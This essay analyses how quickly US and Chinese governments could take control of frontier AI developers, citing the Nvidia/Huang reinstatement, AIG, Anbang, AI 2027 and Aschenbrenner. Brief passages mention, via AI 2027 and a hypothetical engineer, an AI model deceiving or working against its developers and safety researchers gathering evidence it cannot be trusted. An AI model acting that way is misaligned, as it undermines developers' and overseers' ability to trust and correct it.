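An American president can influence who runs a company without a takeover law. WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and that the board refused to take him back on 17 November. According to the article, the board reinstated him six days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return in public and in private.

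Trump said that Nvidia's board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". CBS News reported in *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) that his officials had spent the weekend working to reinstate Huang and had given the company assurances. Nvidia said senior officials' input had convinced it that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

The government also took six days to gain control of AIG. But Huang was easy to impose because many employees and investors had signed a petition for his return, and the government gained no operating control, since Huang answers to Nvidia's board. Installing an outsider at an AI developer would be much harder. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

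Beijing can use exit bans and detention to put more pressure on a founder who resists. If he gave in, it could probably place its own people in the company within days, as Hainan province did at HNA. If he still refused, officials would have to find a legal way around his votes, which could take longer.

### Noticing the jump

American officials mostly depend on developers to tell them about new models. The government's voluntary review scheme asks for models only 30 days before public release, according to Engadget. That could be too late if the developer has already used the model internally for months. In *AI 2027*, Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing about OpenBrain's best models because its agreement covers only models released to outsiders.

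The White House accord of September 2026 may help a little, because its internal controls cover training as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But companies can monitor a model closely without telling the government what they find.

Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, is due to examine whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has 120 days to report to the president. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would almost double in that time. Even if the government then introduced such a requirement, developers might not have to report a sudden improvement in a model that had not caused any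 incident.

China's government has more channels for learning what happens inside its companies, such as Party committees and the state fund's stake in DeepSeek. But these channels work only if someone recognises a breakthrough and is willing to report it. A Party official may not understand a technical result, and a founder may prefer to hide a result if reporting it would lead to travel limits for his staff.

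People lower down may also fear blame for reporting bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid. An engineer who thought a model was deceiving its developers might likewise keep quiet, especially if a province had invested heavily in the company.

American engineers also have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning could make their company cancel a product launch or lead to an export order. But they can go to the press or Congress more easily than Chinese engineers can. In *AI 2027*, the public doesn't learn that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company until a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A similar leak in China would be less likely to reach the public. Senior Chinese officials might still hear of the problem privately, so the difference matters most when lower-level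 officials want to hide it.

### Agreeing that it is an emergency

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects Washington to react to AI late and then forcefully. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he compares this with the American response to Covid. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than a tenth of national income.

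His other example is the atomic bomb. President Roosevelt received a warning signed by Albert Einstein in 1939 and set up a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and got only $6,000. In March 1941, the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and a full-scale programme started only in December 1941, about two years after the warning. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years.

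Officials might recognise the importance of a jump in AI faster than they recognised that of the bomb, because they can try a working model themselves. But several good models in a row could get them used to surprises. In *AI 2027*, someone in the US government mentions nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027. The president's advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalisation would destroy the company's value, so he only adds security requirements to its military contract. The government does not join the company's management until October, eight months later. About as much time passed between the detention of Anbang's chairman and the company's takeover.

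The Trump administration's public position in autumn 2026 would make a quick emergency decision less likely. Crowell & Moring described its approach as light regulation, and Trump called it "self-policing". OpenAI's Sam Altman said in March that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. A serious incident could change the president's mind quickly, though, and he could then stop a model without waiting for Congress.

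China's chain of command could speed up or slow down this stage. If the top leaders thought AI was an emergency, they would not have to persuade courts, an opposition party or a sceptical press. But if they didn't see it that way, nobody below them could easily make the decision instead.

### Getting from the decision to access

China would probably be faster once its leadership had decided. Beijing could coordinate police, regulators, state investors and provincial governments to take over an AI developer, much as it coordinated several agencies at Anbang. It might not have to choose a single legal power at first, because it could use informal pressure while its lawyers prepared a legal basis.

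American officials would need to settle on a legal basis earlier. They could start with export controls and negotiate for more, but a president who wanted operating control might have to choose between relying on a weak claim of authority and seeking a new law. The time spent choosing could matter more than a later court case, since a judge might need weeks to undo a seizure.

To run a developer, either government would need passwords, staff who understood the systems and access to data centres that might belong to other companies, so occupying its offices would not be enough. In *AI 2027*, everyone working on OpenBrain's models has to get a security clearance within two months. If progress were ten times faster, the length of tasks AI could complete would grow about 30-fold in that time.

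Computing power is also slow to move. According to jhallard, a government could transfer an existing data centre to another developer within weeks if that developer could use it, but new chip orders take months or years. A government that kept the same staff in the same data centres would avoid this delay, so the fastest takeover would probably change very little on the first day, as at Anbang.

### Why coercion might drive researchers away

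The former engineer thinks the state would end up controlling a developer that was no longer at the frontier. A steel mill can keep producing under a new manager because its workers know the process, but a frontier AI developer has no settled process. It relies on a few specialists who know why earlier experiments failed and which ideas are worth trying next. Much of this knowledge is not written down, so officials can't seize it.

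Those specialists can also leave easily. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they can join a competitor. Many of the most important specialists are already rich and care more about the work and its purpose than about earning more money. The engineer points to Meta, which hired top researchers from competitors for tens of millions of dollars each but had not regained a place among the leading American developers.

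jhallard illustrates the argument with an invented escalation of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The government forces the company to retrain a model that refuses certain military tasks. Employees work shorter hours and spend more time protecting themselves with paperwork, so the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems follow human intentions. The rest of the company has to reorganise around the gaps.

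Investors then worry that the government will take the company's technology. The company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy, and the government offers loan guarantees in return for board seats. More classified work requires security clearances and divides the staff. Customers gradually switch to better models, which leaves the company with less revenue and less data for training its next model.

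The bailout in this story resembles AIG's. But the story depends on many things going wrong in sequence, including a fight with Washington cutting off a developer's funding. Anthropic's stock-market value in November 2026 suggests that such a fight does not necessarily have that effect.

Anthropic's case is a poor test of the rest of the argument because the government never forced it to retrain a model. Since the company refused to give in, employees who might otherwise have resigned had a reason to stay.

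The older takeovers don't help much either. Anbang and AIG kept operating under new bosses, but their staff mainly had to run an existing business. None of the companies had to invent something new every few months to keep up with competitors.

Beijing could use its travel limits to keep researchers in the country. Washington has some leverage over foreign researchers through their visas, though jhallard thinks using it could do more harm than seizing computers. If researchers left an American developer for a domestic competitor, the government would lose control of them, but the country would keep their skills. It would lose those skills too if the researchers moved abroad or stopped doing research.

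### Whether the argument survives automated research

A government has less reason to fear losing researchers if AI does most of the research. jhallard accepts this and calls it the "shrinking leverage window". A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to influence executives, for example through board seats and personal liability. A government might therefore wait until the researchers mattered less.

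In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses some employees to the clearance rules in May 2027, but this does little damage because so much of the work is automated. By June, losing every human researcher would halve the speed of its research. AI has by then made its algorithms improve ten times faster than they would otherwise, so the company could still improve them about five times faster than human researchers working without AI.

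If this is roughly right, the engineer's warning applies mainly to the period before research is automated. But if a government waited for automation, its delay would run into the takeoff, when each lost week would do the most harm. It would also have to know when the staff had become replaceable, which is hard to judge even inside a company. The engineer thinks the last 50 people might keep enormous influence indefinitely.

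Employees may also keep political influence after their work becomes less important. OpenBrain's staff stop the White House from replacing the chief executive in October, months after most of them stopped making useful contributions to the research. A government might still give way to employees it no longer needed if their protests turned the public against it.

Losing alignment researchers could do harm out of proportion to their number. According to jhallard, they may be the first to resign, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain dismisses people sympathetic to AI safety in case they become whistleblowers. The alignment researchers who remain later assemble the evidence that OpenBrain's best model can't be trusted. A state that lost such people could stay at the frontier while becoming less able to tell whether its AI was safe.

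Automation might help Beijing more than Washington to take control of an AI developer, because China has stronger powers over individual founders and executives. But it would also make computing power more important, and China has less of it. *AI 2027* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 at about 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for OpenBrain alone and 70 per cent for all American companies. Beijing could therefore take control of its best developer before Washington did the same and still fall further behind.

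### Published scenarios and the historical record

The most detailed published scenarios for the United States involve less outright seizure than the word "nationalisation" suggests. In *AI 2027*, several officials end up sitting with company leaders on a joint management committee, which falls short of operating control unless the officials can overrule the executives. The government obtains these seats by expanding a contract, much as the Federal Reserve gained control of AIG through conditions on a loan.

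The same scenario's contingency plan looks less realistic. Under the plan, if America's lead came under threat, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. The Act no longer allows the government to requisition property, so the companies would almost certainly sue, although the government might be able to use the data centres until a court ruled.

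Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge or form a joint venture with the government and cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would probably approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. He doubts this would need formal nationalisation and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

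AIG and HNA are good precedents for voluntary agreement under pressure, but both companies urgently needed money, and each dealt with the government alone. Aschenbrenner's project would require several wealthy competitors to agree at once. The only group takeover in this comparison was of the nine Tomorrow Group firms, which all had the same owner. By autumn 2026, the American developers had agreed to a one-page voluntary accord but were not known to be planning a merger. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because the dates he gave had not yet passed and he expected the government to move late.

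Aschenbrenner thinks earlier involvement would be better, because officials would need a couple of years to improve security and build a working organisation. *America's Superintelligence Project* makes a similar case, citing the danger of spying and sabotage. Both plans imply that fast legal control would not be enough, since a government that took over a company in a week could still need much longer to secure it.

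*AI 2027* imagines a much more forceful policy in China. Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and takes about a year to bring the best researchers into one group led by the country's top AI developer. The group gets nearly half of China's AI computing power and builds a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant.

None of this was known to have happened by autumn 2026, when DeepSeek was raising private money and provinces were still backing competing companies. The merger may take more than a year. At Baoshang, the authorities needed 342 days to move most of one bank's business into a successor, and they didn't have to make rival research teams work together. Chinese authorities might move faster if they thought they were losing a race, but the leaders in the scenario already believe they are.

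In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies. He expects government influence to grow gradually through share purchases, contracts, export controls and vetoes, and considers this a form of nationalisation that has already begun. The US government's actions in 2026 look more like this than like a Manhattan Project. But most of these measures don't let officials run a company, so during a takeoff they would help more with stopping a model than with directing research.

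A government could also gain control if AI progress disappointed investors. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable in the market, according to InternetUA. This would most resemble the historical cases, because a company running out of money would have little power to refuse. In a rapid takeoff, investors would probably compete to fund a developer, so the government would lack that advantage.
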